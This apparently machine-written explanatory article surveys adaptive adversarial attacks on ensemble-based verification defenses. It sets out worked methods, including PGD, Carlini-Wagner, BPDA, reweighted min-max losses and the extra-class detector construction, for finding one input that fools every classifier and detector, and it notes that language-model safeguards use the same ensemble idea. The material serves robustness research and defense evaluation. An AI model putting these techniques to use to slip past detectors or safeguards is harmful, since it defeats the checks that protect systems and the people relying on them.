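# Adaptive Attacks Against Ensemble-Based Verification Defenses in Machine Learning

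## What is an ensemble-based verification defense, and what must an attacker do to beat it?

An ensemble-based verification defense protects a machine-learning system against inputs altered to make it fail. The system passes each input through several models or detectors, called members, and trusts the result only if their combined output meets a fixed rule, such as unanimous agreement, majority agreement or no alarm from any detector. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, but spam filters, network-intrusion detectors and language-model safeguards use the same idea. In an adaptive attack, someone who knows the members and the rule looks for a single input that gets past the whole defense.

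Feature squeezing, which Xu, Evans and Qi proposed in 2017, is a simple example. A neural network classifies three versions of an image: the original, a copy with fewer color levels, and a copy in which a filter has replaced each pixel with the median of its neighborhood. For each version, the network produces a list of probabilities, one per class. The system compares the three lists in pairs and rejects the image if the largest gap exceeds a threshold. A clean image tends to get similar probabilities for all three versions. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) explains that an altered image often does not, because reducing the color depth removes small changes spread over many pixels, and smoothing removes large changes to a few. The system has only one network, but each pairing of filter and network counts as a member of the ensemble because it can give a different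 answer.

### Attackers and their budgets

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. If a model f correctly classifies an image x with true label y, an altered image x′ is an adversarial example when f(x′) ≠ y and the distance ‖x′ − x‖ is at most ε, a limit called the perturbation budget.

Most of the work reported here measures that distance with either the L∞ or the L2 norm. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. A budget of 8/255, common in tests on CIFAR-10 (a collection of small color photographs in ten classes), lets the attacker shift every value by up to eight of the 255 steps between dark and bright. The L2 norm is Euclidean distance, √Σ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)², which combines the changes across the image. Shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces an L2 distance of about 1.7, more than three times the usual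 L2 budget of 0.5, so a robustness figure means little unless its norm is stated. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) acknowledge that such budgets are an imperfect match for real threats. They defend them because they are precise and set a minimum standard, since a system that fails under a small budget will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker.

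An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, whereas a targeted attack must produce a label t chosen in advance, which is harder. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) observe in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that this is why most attack papers report targeted results and most defense papers report untargeted ones.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A static attacker uses a standard attack that ignores the defense. An adaptive attacker knows the defense and designs the attack for it. White-box access means full knowledge of the members' architectures, their weights and the combining rule. If the defense draws random numbers when it answers, the attacker knows their distribution but not the values drawn. This assumption follows Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule of cryptography since 1883, that a system must stay secure even when its design is public. Carlini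 and colleagues let a defender hold a secret only if the defender can easily replace it and nobody can extract it by querying the system. They consider tests against non-adaptive attackers "of very limited utility".

The quantity that matters in the end is adversarial risk, the expected error when the attacker picks the worst allowed perturbation for each input:

E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max L(f(x′), y) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε ]

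L is a loss function, a number that grows as the answer gets worse. Researchers usually can't compute that maximum exactly for a large network, so they run an attack instead and report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly. The attack may miss some inputs that would fool the model, so robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robustness, and a better attack can only lower it.

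### Answering correctly and refusing to answer

Some ensembles are designed to return the right label even for an altered input. Others are designed only to detect that something is wrong with an input and reject it. Rejection looks easier, because the attacker must then find an input that the system both mislabels and accepts. But a detector can also reject unaltered inputs by mistake, and one that rejects everything is safe but useless. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend plotting how much accuracy on unaltered inputs a defense loses as its rejection threshold tightens.

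Many designs combine the two aims. *Robust Deep Learning Ensemble against Deception* (2020) presents *XEnsemble*, a "model verification ensemble defense" that first removes noise from the input, then compares the outputs of several accurate models and treats disagreement as a sign of an attack. The rationale is that different networks have different gradients, so one adversarial example often pushes them toward different wrong labels.

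### Combining rules and what defeats them

The attack's difficulty depends heavily on the rule. The ensemble has M members. For input x, member j assigns probability pⱼ(x, k) to class k and ranks class fⱼ(x) highest. Where separate detectors guard a classifier f, detector j raises an alarm when its score Dⱼ(x) is above zero. The table gives the condition that some x′ within the budget must meet for an untargeted attack to succeed.

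| Rule | What the system does | The attacker succeeds if | Must every member fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Returns the class with the highest mean probability | Σⱼ pⱼ(x′, k) > Σⱼ pⱼ(x′, y) for some k ≠ y | No |
| Majority | Returns the class with more than half the votes | fⱼ(x′) = k for more than M/2 members and one k ≠ y | No |
| Unanimity | Returns a class only if all members choose it | fⱼ(x′) = k for every j and one k ≠ y | Yes |
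| Any-detector veto | Rejects if any detector raises an alarm | f(x′) ≠ y and maxⱼ Dⱼ(x′) ≤ 0 | Yes |
| Disagreement threshold | Rejects if any two members differ by more than τ; otherwise returns f₁(x) | f₁(x′) ≠ y and Σₖ \|pᵢ(x′, k) − pⱼ(x′, k)\| ≤ τ for every pair i, j | Very nearly |
| Random choice | Picks member j with probability αⱼ | The total αⱼ of the members that answer correctly is smaller for x′ than for x | No |

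If an ensemble averages its members' probabilities, a single fooled member can change the result. Suppose two members give the true class 0.55 and a wrong class 0.45, while a third gives them 0.02 and 0.98. The wrong class wins by a total of 1.88 to 1.12, although two of the three members were right. Majority voting prevents this because it ignores confidence, but an attacker can still beat it by making two of the three members choose the same wrong label.

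If any detector can veto an input, the attacker has to evade all of them and fool the classifier as well. A unanimity rule is similarly strict, because the attacker has to make every member give the same wrong label, even if the attacker has no preference about which one. A defense by Abbasi and Gagné uses a majority vote when its specialist classifiers are not unanimous, and treats a low share of votes as a sign of attack.

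A disagreement threshold τ is slightly looser than unanimity. Each member's probabilities sum to one, so two lists within τ of each other can differ by at most τ/2 on the true class. He et al. used a threshold of 0.3076 for feature squeezing on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. When an attack succeeds, the member whose answer the system returns is wrong, so it gives the true class at most 0.5, and the others can give it at most about 0.65. A member may therefore still favor the right answer, but only weakly. *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples* (2017) measures disagreement by rank. Its system adds up the ranks that the members give each label and rejects the input if even the lowest total is too high.

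An ensemble that chooses a member at random is the easiest kind to beat. If the defense draws one of three members with equal probability, an image that fools one of them produces an error a third of the time. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) counts any such drop in mean accuracy as a success, assuming the attacker cannot tamper with the draw. *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (2026) describes a hybrid system that draws several classifiers at random for each input and sums their probabilities.

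### The attacker's standard tools

**Projected gradient descent (PGD).** The gradient of the loss with respect to the image gives, for every pixel, the direction of change that raises the loss fastest. The attacker starts from a random point within the budget, takes a small step in that direction, pulls the image back inside the budget if it has strayed, and repeats. For an L∞ budget the update is

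xᵢ₊₁ = Proj(xᵢ + α · sign(∇L(xᵢ, y)))

with step size α. The older fast gradient sign method takes one such step and stops. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attacker relying on gradients alone would do much better. They also put PGD to defensive use in adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples generated against it.

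**The Carlini-Wagner attack.** PGD fixes the budget and maximizes the damage. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turned the problem round and looked for the smallest perturbation δ that works at all:

minimize ‖δ‖₂² + c · g(x + δ), where g(x′) = max(maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ)

Z stands for the logits, the raw class scores before the network converts them into probabilities. The term g stays positive as long as some other class outscores the target t. The constant c balances the attack's success against the size of the distortion, and a binary search finds the smallest c that still produces a misclassification. Raising κ forces the target class to outscore the others by a larger margin, which requires more distortion. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes this formulation as a stronger benchmark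 than the fast gradient sign method. It is useful for ensembles because researchers can compare the distortion needed to beat the whole defense with the distortion needed to beat one member. Attacking several members at once also requires a new loss function.

**Gradient substitution (BPDA).** Both attacks need a usable gradient, which many defenses lack. Gradient masking occurs when a defense makes gradients useless to an attacker although adversarial examples still exist. Rounding pixels to fewer color levels does this, because a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value, and so the loss, unchanged. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced backward pass differentiable approximation to get around the problem. The attacker runs the real defense forward, then replaces the component that blocks the gradient with a smooth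 stand-in when computing the gradient backward. For a filter whose output resembles its input, the stand-in can return its input unchanged. Using the stand-in in the forward pass as well worked far worse or failed. The paper examined nine defenses from one 2018 conference. Seven relied on obscured gradients, and the paper's attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. *CEAR* (2026) still obfuscates gradients, by adding noise to its members' outputs before they vote, and has a separate method for certifying robustness.

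**Averaging over randomness.** If a defense behaves randomly, a gradient from one run may point the wrong way on the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many runs, (1/n) Σᵢ ∇L(fᵣᵢ(x), y), where each rᵢ is a fresh draw of the randomness. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced the technique to make physical objects that fool a classifier from many viewpoints. If the defense randomly picks one of a few known members, the attacker can compute the average without sampling by summing the members' gradients, each weighted by its probability αⱼ of being picked.

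AutoAttack, introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), combines four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different loss functions. The third, FAB, minimizes the perturbation, and the fourth, Square Attack, searches at random without gradients. An input counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than originally reported for 48 of 49 published models without a random component, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13 of them. For randomized defenses, Croce and Hein dropped FAB and averaged 20 gradients per PGD step. The public leaderboard RobustBench uses AutoAttack to score more than 120 defense models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*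 (2022).

Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimal test, and it does not replace an adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented thirteen published defenses, nearly all of which had already undergone some adaptive evaluation. They found that no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen and concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

### Why independence looks like protection

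The argument for an ensemble is that detectors that fail independently rarely fail together. Suppose each of three detectors misses 10% of adversarial examples. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same example with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Under a majority rule, where two misses are enough for the attack to succeed, the probability is 2.8%. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) formalizes this argument: if members fail independently on an adversarial input, the chance that a majority vote fails falls exponentially with the number of members. A related result allows weak correlation between failures.

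Proposals for new defenses often make this argument. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) describes fooling a majority of models as substantially harder than fooling one, and *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) recommends voting among diverse models, arguing that their errors are independent.

The reasoning comes from N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the outputs go to a vote. Even without an attacker, the versions can fail together more often than they would if their errors were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated a well-known 1986 experiment with AI-written programs. They ran 48 versions on a million random inputs and counted 429 cases in which two or more failed together, compared with about 115 expected under independence.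 These correlated errors made voting less effective, but it still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for groups of three.

Classifiers can fail together for at least two reasons. *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2024) points out that models trained on similar tasks tend to get the same difficult examples wrong. Adversarial examples also transfer, so one built against one model often succeeds against another that the attacker never accessed. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) tested transferred attacks on ensembles of network-intrusion detectors and found success rates of 0.60 against majority voting and 0.55 against averaging.

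An adaptive attacker breaks a more basic assumption, that inputs are chosen without regard to the members' errors. The 0.1% joint failure rate was for examples made without looking at all three detectors, and an attacker who does look has no reason to draw from that pool. This attacker succeeds if some perturbation within the budget defeats all the members at once and a search can find it. Carlini and colleagues illustrate the difference with a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing it, while a worst-case analysis may find the failure directly. If joint failures did make up 0.1% of the perturbations allowed around some image, an attacker guessing at random would need about a thousand tries on average to find one.

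## How does an attacker search for one input that fools all members?

PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack both follow the gradient of a single number, but an ensemble produces many numbers, because each member has its own class scores or alarm score. The rule that combines them usually has no useful gradient, since votes and rejections change in jumps, so the attacker writes one smooth loss function that approximates the whole defense. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, attacked ten detection methods and found that the most obvious loss function often made a defense look much more robust than it was.

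### Adding up the members' losses

The simplest method is to give every member its own loss and add them. He and colleagues did this against Abbasi and Gagné's ensemble of specialists:

loss(x′) = ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · Σⱼ J(Zⱼ(x′), t)

Zⱼ is the list of logits from member j, and J is a penalty that stays high until that member predicts the target class t. The distortion term and the constant c work as they do in an attack on a single model. The sum covers the general classifier and only those specialists that can output t.

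The choice of J matters most for members that the image already fools. The Carlini-Wagner penalty has a floor, so a member stops contributing once the target class leads by the margin κ. PGD usually maximizes cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability of the true class. This loss has no upper bound, and its gradient with respect to the true class's logit has size 1 − p. A member that still gives the true class a probability of 0.99 contributes a gradient of size 0.01, while a fooled member that gives it 0.05 contributes 0.95. Each PGD step on the sum then depends mostly on the member that is already fooled.

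Dong, Zhang and Yu (2018), in *CAAD 2018*, had a similar problem when they trained a network to generate adversarial images against ten classifiers. Once the images fooled one classifier, a few more training steps made them fool it more strongly. To stop one classifier from dominating the training, they limited each classifier's loss to a minimum of −0.9, when it could otherwise fall to −1.

Differences in gradient scale can also let one member dominate. Tramèr and colleagues note that the gradient of cross-entropy can be 10⁻⁵ or smaller when a classifier is confident and close to 1 when its top two classes are nearly tied. The gradient of a margin loss, which compares two logits directly, rarely varies by more than a factor of ten. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) shows that a margin loss can still steer the attack in a poor direction when the gradient of one term overwhelms that of the other,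 and proposes a two-stage attack that explores the terms separately.

An attacker can leave a member without a usable gradient out of the sum. In their attack on feature squeezing, He and colleagues took gradients only from the network's outputs on the original and smoothed images. They used the copy with fewer colors only to check candidates, and kept those that passed the full disagreement test.

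### Turning detectors into an extra class

When separate detectors guard a classifier, adding a penalty for each one works in principle, but every new term needs a suitable weight. Carlini and Wagner avoided this by merging a classifier with N classes and its detector into one function, G, with N + 1 classes. The extra class means "adversarial". He and colleagues extended the construction to several detectors by using the highest detector score:

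G(i) = Z(i) for the ordinary classes i = 1, …, N

G(N+1) = (D + 1) · maxᵢ Z(i), where D = maxⱼ Dⱼ

Suppose the classifier's logits are (2, 5, 1) and three detectors give scores of −0.3, −0.1 and −0.6. The highest score is −0.1, so the extra logit is (1 − 0.1) × 5 = 4.5. The largest entry of G is still 5, and the input passes as class 2. If one detector's score rises to +0.2, the extra logit becomes (1 + 0.2) × 5 = 6, so the "adversarial" class has the largest logit and the system rejects the input. The gap between the extra class and the leading class is the highest detector score, D, times the largest classifier logit, which gives −0.5 in the first case and +1 in the second. The gap becomes positive exactly when at least one detector raises an alarm.

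The attacker can now run the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack on G with any target class except N + 1. If G assigns the target class, the classifier has misclassified the input as intended and no detector has flagged it. On CIFAR-10, the attack's average L2 distortion was 0.18 against a network guarded by three detectors, up from 0.11 for the unguarded network.

The construction works only if the largest logit is positive. With logits of (−4, −2, −5) and D = −0.1, the extra logit is −1.8, which is greater than −2, so G rejects an input that every detector accepts. With D = +0.2, the extra logit is −2.4, so G accepts an input that the real system rejects. Adding a large enough constant to every logit makes the largest one positive without changing the classifier's probabilities, which depend only on differences between logits.

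Carlini and Wagner chose this formula because it is mostly linear. The best c is roughly the inverse of the magnitude of the loss gradient, so if the loss changed by several orders of magnitude during the search, no single c would work throughout. They used logits instead of probabilities for the same reason.

Because the extra logit uses the maximum over detectors, only the detector with the highest score influences it at each step. The attack therefore works on that detector until another one overtakes it, and may then undo some of its earlier progress.

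### Averaging outputs or averaging losses

The attacker can also get a single target by averaging the members' outputs and computing one loss from the result, as if the ensemble were one large network. This can send the search in a different direction than averaging the members' losses would.

Consider two members and two classes. Member A is confidently correct, with logits of 10 for the true class and 0 for the wrong one, so its probability for the true class is 0.99995. Member B is already wrong, with logits of 0 for the true class and 4 for the wrong one, so its probability for the true class is 0.018. The table shows how much four objectives respond to a small change in each member's lead for the true class. PGD usually rescales its steps, so the ratio between the two columns matters more than the absolute size of the values.

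| Objective | Response to A, still right | Response to B, already wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the members' cross-entropy losses | 0.00002 | 0.49 |
| Cross-entropy of the averaged probabilities | 0.00004 | 0.017 |
| Cross-entropy of the averaged logits | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| Average lead of the true class, counting only members that are still right | 0.5 | 0 |

Averaging the losses gives B about 20,000 times as much weight as A, although A is the only member left to fool. Averaging the logits gives the two equal weight. Only the last objective, a margin loss with a floor at zero, puts all the weight on A.

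This helps explain the common finding in attack research that averaging logits works better than averaging probabilities or losses. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) cites earlier experiments with this result, and therefore attacks three networks through their averaged logits, with equal weights. Averaged logits are a sensible default if the alternative is a sum of cross-entropies, but they are not necessarily the best choice against a particular defense.

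The attack should also average the same quantity as the defense, whether logits or probabilities. *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting* (2022) re-examined a defense by Pinot and colleagues that combines two classifiers. The original attack averaged the classifiers' logits and left a robust accuracy of 60.72%. An attack that averaged their probabilities cut it to 37.37%, below the 45.08% that standard adversarial training achieved with one model of the same architecture. Averaging logits makes sense against *E-SMAD* (2026), because that defense bases its decision on the averaged logits of several student networks.

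### Shifting weight toward members that still resist

Equal weights work well when the members are equally hard to fool. If one member is much harder to fool than the rest, the attacker can increase its weight during the search.

Perdomo and Singer (2019), in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, describe the problem as a zero-sum game. The defender picks a classifier from a known set, possibly at random, and the attacker picks a perturbation within the budget. The attacker wants the error rate to be high whichever classifier the defender picks, so the goal is to maximize the smallest error rate in the set:

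max over q of min over c of P[c(x + v) ≠ y], with v drawn from q

Here c is a classifier and q is a probability distribution over perturbations v. The attacker may need a distribution because sometimes no single perturbation fools every classifier. The algorithm, called multiplicative weights, works as follows:

1. Give all n classifiers equal weight.
2. Find the perturbation that causes the largest weighted error. This is the attacker's best response.
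3. Multiply the weight of every classifier it fooled by 1 − β, then rescale the weights to sum to one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and finally choose at random among the perturbations found.

Suppose there are three classifiers, β = 0.5, and the first perturbation fools two of them. The weights of those two fall from 1/3 to 0.25 each, and the third classifier's weight rises to 0.5, so the next search concentrates on the third. If step 2 is always exact, the number of rounds needed to get within δ of the best possible result grows only as ln n / δ².

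Step 2 is the hard part. With n linear classifiers and k classes, the input space divides into kⁿ regions, and each classifier gives the same answer throughout a region. An exact search looks for the nearest point in every region. Five classifiers make 243 regions for three classes and 100,000 for ten. Perdomo and Singer proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether some perturbation produces exactly a given weighted error, which means that no efficient method is known for large sets. This result is little help to a defender who requires unanimity, because in the cases constructed for the proof, only hitting an exact intermediate error is hard, and a tiny perturbation fools all the classifiers at once.

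For neural networks, they replaced the exact search with PGD on a weighted sum of losses, each of which drops to zero when its network is fooled. They tested this on five pretrained ImageNet classifiers with different architectures, using 100 images that all five classified correctly and perturbations with an L2 norm of at most 0.8. For each image, they recorded the accuracy of whichever classifier did best under attack, and averaged this over the images.

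| Attack on the five ImageNet networks | Average accuracy of the five | Accuracy of the best one |
|---|---|---|
| Best attack on a single network | 70.2% | 99% |
| Attack on the averaged logits | 26.2% | 55% |
| One round of the game | 16.2% | 36% |
| Full game, 30 rounds | 15.1% | 24.2% |

The first three attacks use one perturbation per image, so the last column shows the share of images on which at least one network was still right, which is the quantity that matters for a unanimity rule. The attack on averaged logits fooled all five networks on 45 of the 100 images, and one round of the game fooled all five on 64. The weights were still equal in that round, so the improvement came from the loss and the search, not from reweighting.

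Perdomo and Singer give two reasons why attacking the average is not enough to fool every member. A member that is already wrong keeps contributing to the gradient, and may pull the search away from inputs that would fool the others. The attack also succeeds as soon as some members' wrong scores outweigh the others' right ones, so it can stop before fooling the rest. They conclude that an ensemble of this kind is only as strong as "its weakest weighted majority".

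Their experiments with linear classifiers show how much the attack depends on the inner search. Five classifiers, each trained on a random quarter of the pixels, distinguished handwritten zeros, ones and twos. Thirty rounds with an exact best response reduced the best classifier's accuracy to 16.8%. Replacing the exact search with PGD left it at 52%, barely below the 55% from attacking the average and above the 30% from a single exact round.

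For a system that lets any member veto an input, randomizing among perturbations doesn't solve the attacker's problem. Each submitted image must still get past every member by itself. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, use changing weights to search for one such image:

minimize over δ, maximize over w: Σⱼ wⱼ Fⱼ(δ) − (γ/2) · ‖w − 1/M‖₂²

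Fⱼ is the attack loss on member j, which falls as the attack gets closer to fooling that member, and the weights w are nonnegative and sum to one. Without the second term, the maximum puts all the weight on the most resistant member, much as the extra-class construction does with detectors, and the search can become unstable. The second term keeps the weights closer to equal. A large γ gives the plain average, and a small one approaches the pure worst case. The attack alternates between one PGD step on the image and one step on the weights, so it takes about as much computation as ordinary PGD on the same ensemble.

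On MNIST, with an L∞ budget of 0.2, equal weights fooled all four models on 48.17% of images. Adjusting the weights raised this to 90.16%. With equal weights, two of the models had almost no accuracy, while the two harder models still classified 41% and 35% of images correctly. Adjusting the weights cut those figures to 7% and 6%, while accuracy on the two easier models rose by less than 1.5 points each. The weight on one hard model rose to 0.45 early in the search and dropped to 0.3 once the attack had made progress against it. On CIFAR-10 the gain was smaller, with an average relative improvement of 17.48%.

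Later attacks adjust the weights differently. *MORA* (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2022) reweights members to attack ensembles trained to limit the transfer of adversarial examples between members, and reports that standard attacks make these ensembles look more robust than they are. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization* (2023) treats each member as a separate objective, and reports separate rates for fooling all members and for fooling an average member.

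Several methods from 2025 and 2026 also compute weights with full access to the members, but they aim to make the attack transfer to a model the attacker can't inspect. *Harmonizing Intra-coherence and Inter-divergence in Ensemble Attacks for Adversarial Transferability* (2025) sets weights by how consistent gradients are within each model and how much they differ between models. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) sets them by how much each model's similarity score has changed since the previous evaluation.

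Such methods may not suit an attack on a veto system. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) lowers each member's weight by an amount proportional to its current loss. The attack tries to reduce that loss, so weight moves away from the members that resist most. That may help a printed patch work on unfamiliar detectors, but Wang and colleagues do the reverse, and a veto system would still reject the input because of the members that lost weight.

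### Matching the loss to the combining rule

Tramèr and colleagues call a loss function consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. An attack with an inconsistent loss can fail even with a perfect optimizer, because the input that maximizes the loss may not be a successful adversarial example. This problem differs from gradient masking, where the loss is right but the optimizer can't maximize it.

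When the defense takes a majority vote, the loss on the members' average probability can be higher for an attack that fails than for one that succeeds. In the earlier example, three members give an image's true class probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.02. With two classes, the attack fails because two members are still correct, even though the cross-entropy of the mean is 0.99. For another image, the probabilities are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.99. The mean is 0.63 and the cross-entropy only 0.46, but the attack succeeds because two members are wrong. An attacker who maximizes this loss would prefer the first image.

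To fool a three-member ensemble that uses majority voting, the attacker needs to fool only the two members that are easiest to push toward the same wrong label. Each member's lead for a target class t is the logit of t minus the highest other logit. The attacker maximizes the second-largest lead, which is positive exactly when at least two members choose t. If the ensemble requires unanimity, the attacker maximizes the smallest lead instead. In both cases, the attacker repeats the search for each wrong class and keeps the best result.

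Such a loss is accurate but can be hard to optimize, because only one member supplies the gradient at a time. An average uses gradients from all members and is sometimes good enough. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a majority vote of three networks with different numerical precision by averaging the networks' probabilities. They knew this loss did not exactly match the vote and planned to write a better one only if it failed, but it reduced accuracy to 1.5%. A successful attack shows that a defense is broken even if the loss is inconsistent, but a failed attack with such a loss is poor evidence that the defense is robust.

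Inconsistent losses can also waste the perturbation budget. One defense in the same study pairs a classifier with a separate detector for each class and uses only the detector for the predicted class. The original evaluation first fooled the classifier, then raised the highest score among the detectors for all wrong classes, which could come from a detector the system would not use. Tramèr and colleagues fixed a target class, pushed the input just past the classifier's boundary into that class, and then raised only the matching detector's score. Trying each wrong class in turn reduced robust accuracy from 30% to 11%, with the system set to reject 5% of unaltered images.

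### Keeping the attack simple

Tramèr and colleagues' main advice from their thirteen attacks is to keep attacks simple. They started as close as possible to plain gradient descent on a suitable loss and added complications only when that failed. A simple attack is easier to debug, and a complicated loss can fail because its terms interfere with one another. The original evaluation of one defense used a loss that summed four terms, only one of which had an adjustable weight. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that any optimizer could satisfy all four. Instead, they built a high-confidence adversarial example, then searched along the straight line between it and the original image for a point that passed both of the detector's tests.

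They also advise attacking the full pipeline wherever possible, especially any step that alters the image before classification. One defense compressed images with a Fourier-type transform. In its original evaluation, the transform neutralized adversarial examples made for the classifier alone. Once the attack included the transform in its gradient calculation, it needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, about the same as for an undefended model.

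A further recommendation is to find the few components that decide the outcome. This is compatible with attacking the whole defense, because the attacker can leave a component out of the loss and still test every candidate against the complete system. One defense used three networks to compute four scores for each class, and Tramèr and colleagues found that only one score varied much between classes. Targeting that score alone reduced the classifier's accuracy to below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the accompanying detector caught only 10% to 20% of the attacks.

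An attacker can simplify the search further with a feature-matching attack, which alters the input until an inner layer of the network produces nearly the same output for it as for an ordinary image from another class. Any detector that uses later layers then receives almost what it would receive from a natural image. Against the CIFAR-10 version of the three-network defense, this attack fooled the classifier and the detector every time with a single loss term. Feature matching is most useful when members share a network. If each has its own, the attacker has to match features in all of them and again balance several losses. Feature matching is also harder against adversarially trained models.

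If the gradient at a single point is misleading, the attacker can average gradients over many nearby points or use an attack that only queries the model's outputs. A defender who combines a new design with adversarial training needs an equally strong attack to generate the training examples. Tramèr and colleagues found several combined defenses that were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the attack used in training missed many adversarial examples that a better attack could find.

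## When does an input that fools every member exist?

Even a perfect search fails if no perturbation within the budget fools every member. For linear classifiers, a short formula gives the smallest perturbation that fools them all. Deep networks often behave almost linearly near a given image, so researchers use the linear case to reason about them.

### The smallest common perturbation for linear members

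Suppose each member chooses between two classes using a linear score that is positive when the member is right. Member i's score on a given image is its margin, mᵢ. A perturbation d lowers that score by wᵢ·d, where wᵢ points in the direction in which the score falls fastest, so the member errs once wᵢ·d reaches mᵢ. To fool that member alone, the attacker would move the image a distance of mᵢ/‖wᵢ‖₂ along wᵢ.

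To fool all M members, d must satisfy M of these conditions at once. Dividing each vector by its margin, uᵢ = wᵢ/mᵢ, turns every condition into uᵢ·d ≥ 1. The convex hull of these vectors is the set of all their weighted averages, with nonnegative weights that sum to one. The smallest perturbation that fools every member has length

min ‖d‖₂ = 1 / (distance from the origin to the convex hull of w₁/m₁, …, w_M/m_M)

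This is a derivation from standard convex duality, and it takes two steps:

1. Nothing shorter works. Let p be any weighted average of the uᵢ. If d fools every member, p·d is an average of numbers that are all at least 1, so it is at least 1 too. It also cannot exceed ‖p‖₂‖d‖₂, so ‖d‖₂ ≥ 1/‖p‖₂. The shortest p gives the strongest bound.
2. This length is enough. Let p* be the point of the hull closest to the origin. Because the hull is convex, uᵢ·p* ≥ ‖p*‖₂² for every i. The perturbation p*/‖p*‖₂² therefore meets every condition, and its length is 1/‖p*‖₂.

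The best direction is thus a weighted average of the members' own vectors. These weights play the same role as those Wang and colleagues' attack adjusts during its search.

Take two members with unit vectors and margins of 1, so that a perturbation of length 1 fools either one alone. The closest point of the hull is halfway between the two vectors, and the angle between them determines the cost of fooling both:

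| Angle between the two vectors | Smallest perturbation that fools both |
|---|---|
| 0° | 1 |
| 60° | 1.15 |
| 90° | 1.41 |
| 120° | 2 |
| 170° | 11.5 |
| 180° | None exists |

Fooling M orthogonal members of this kind takes a perturbation of size √M. If the members are at different distances r₁, …, r_M from an error, the required size is √(r₁² + … + r_M²), so the member farthest from an error can account for most of it. For example, fooling three orthogonal members at distances of 1, 1 and 5 takes a perturbation of size 5.2.

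A budget above the largest single-member distance is necessary to fool every linear classifier, but it is not sufficient, although Perdomo and Singer state that it is. In the 90° example, a perturbation of length 1 can fool either member alone, but fooling both takes a length of 1.41.

An experiment with five linear classifiers shows how much a perturbation's direction matters. Attacks computed against one classifier at a time left some other classifier correct on at least 99% of images, even at an L2 length of 40, because the classifiers used mostly different pixels. An exact search over all five found a perturbation of length 1.57 that fooled every classifier on about five images in six.

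For an L∞ budget, the same formula holds if the distance to the hull is measured in the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. Orthogonality then matters less than which pixels the members share. Two members that use separate pixels have orthogonal vectors, yet fooling both takes no larger L∞ budget than fooling the harder one, because the budget limits each pixel separately. If two members give every pixel a weight of the same magnitude, but their signs differ on half the pixels, their vectors are also orthogonal. Fooling both then takes twice the L∞ budget of fooling one, because changes to the pixels where the signs differ help against one member and hurt against the other.

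### Ten members and 3,072 pixel values

A common perturbation exists unless the convex hull of the members' vectors contains the origin. If it does, some weighted average of the vectors is zero, so no change can lower every score at once. With two members, this happens only when their vectors point in exactly opposite directions. It never happens when the vectors are linearly independent, however many members there are.

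A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so ten linear members impose ten conditions on 3,072 unknowns. If their weight vectors are independent, the perturbations that bring all ten scores exactly to zero form a 3,062-dimensional space. With ten classes and a unanimity rule, each member must rank the target class above nine others, but the resulting 90 conditions are still far fewer than the unknowns. A common perturbation would be impossible only if the vectors cancelled exactly, which would happen only by coincidence in separately trained members. Ten members are therefore very unlikely to rule out a common perturbation, though they can make it too large for the attacker's budget or the valid range of pixel values.

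The cost again depends on the angles. If ten unit vectors with margins of 1 all have the same cosine c with one another, the smallest common perturbation has length √(10/(1 + 9c)):

| Angle between each pair | Cosine | Smallest perturbation that fools all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 0.5 | 1.35 |
| 84.3° | 0.1 | 2.29 |
| 90° | 0 | 3.16 |
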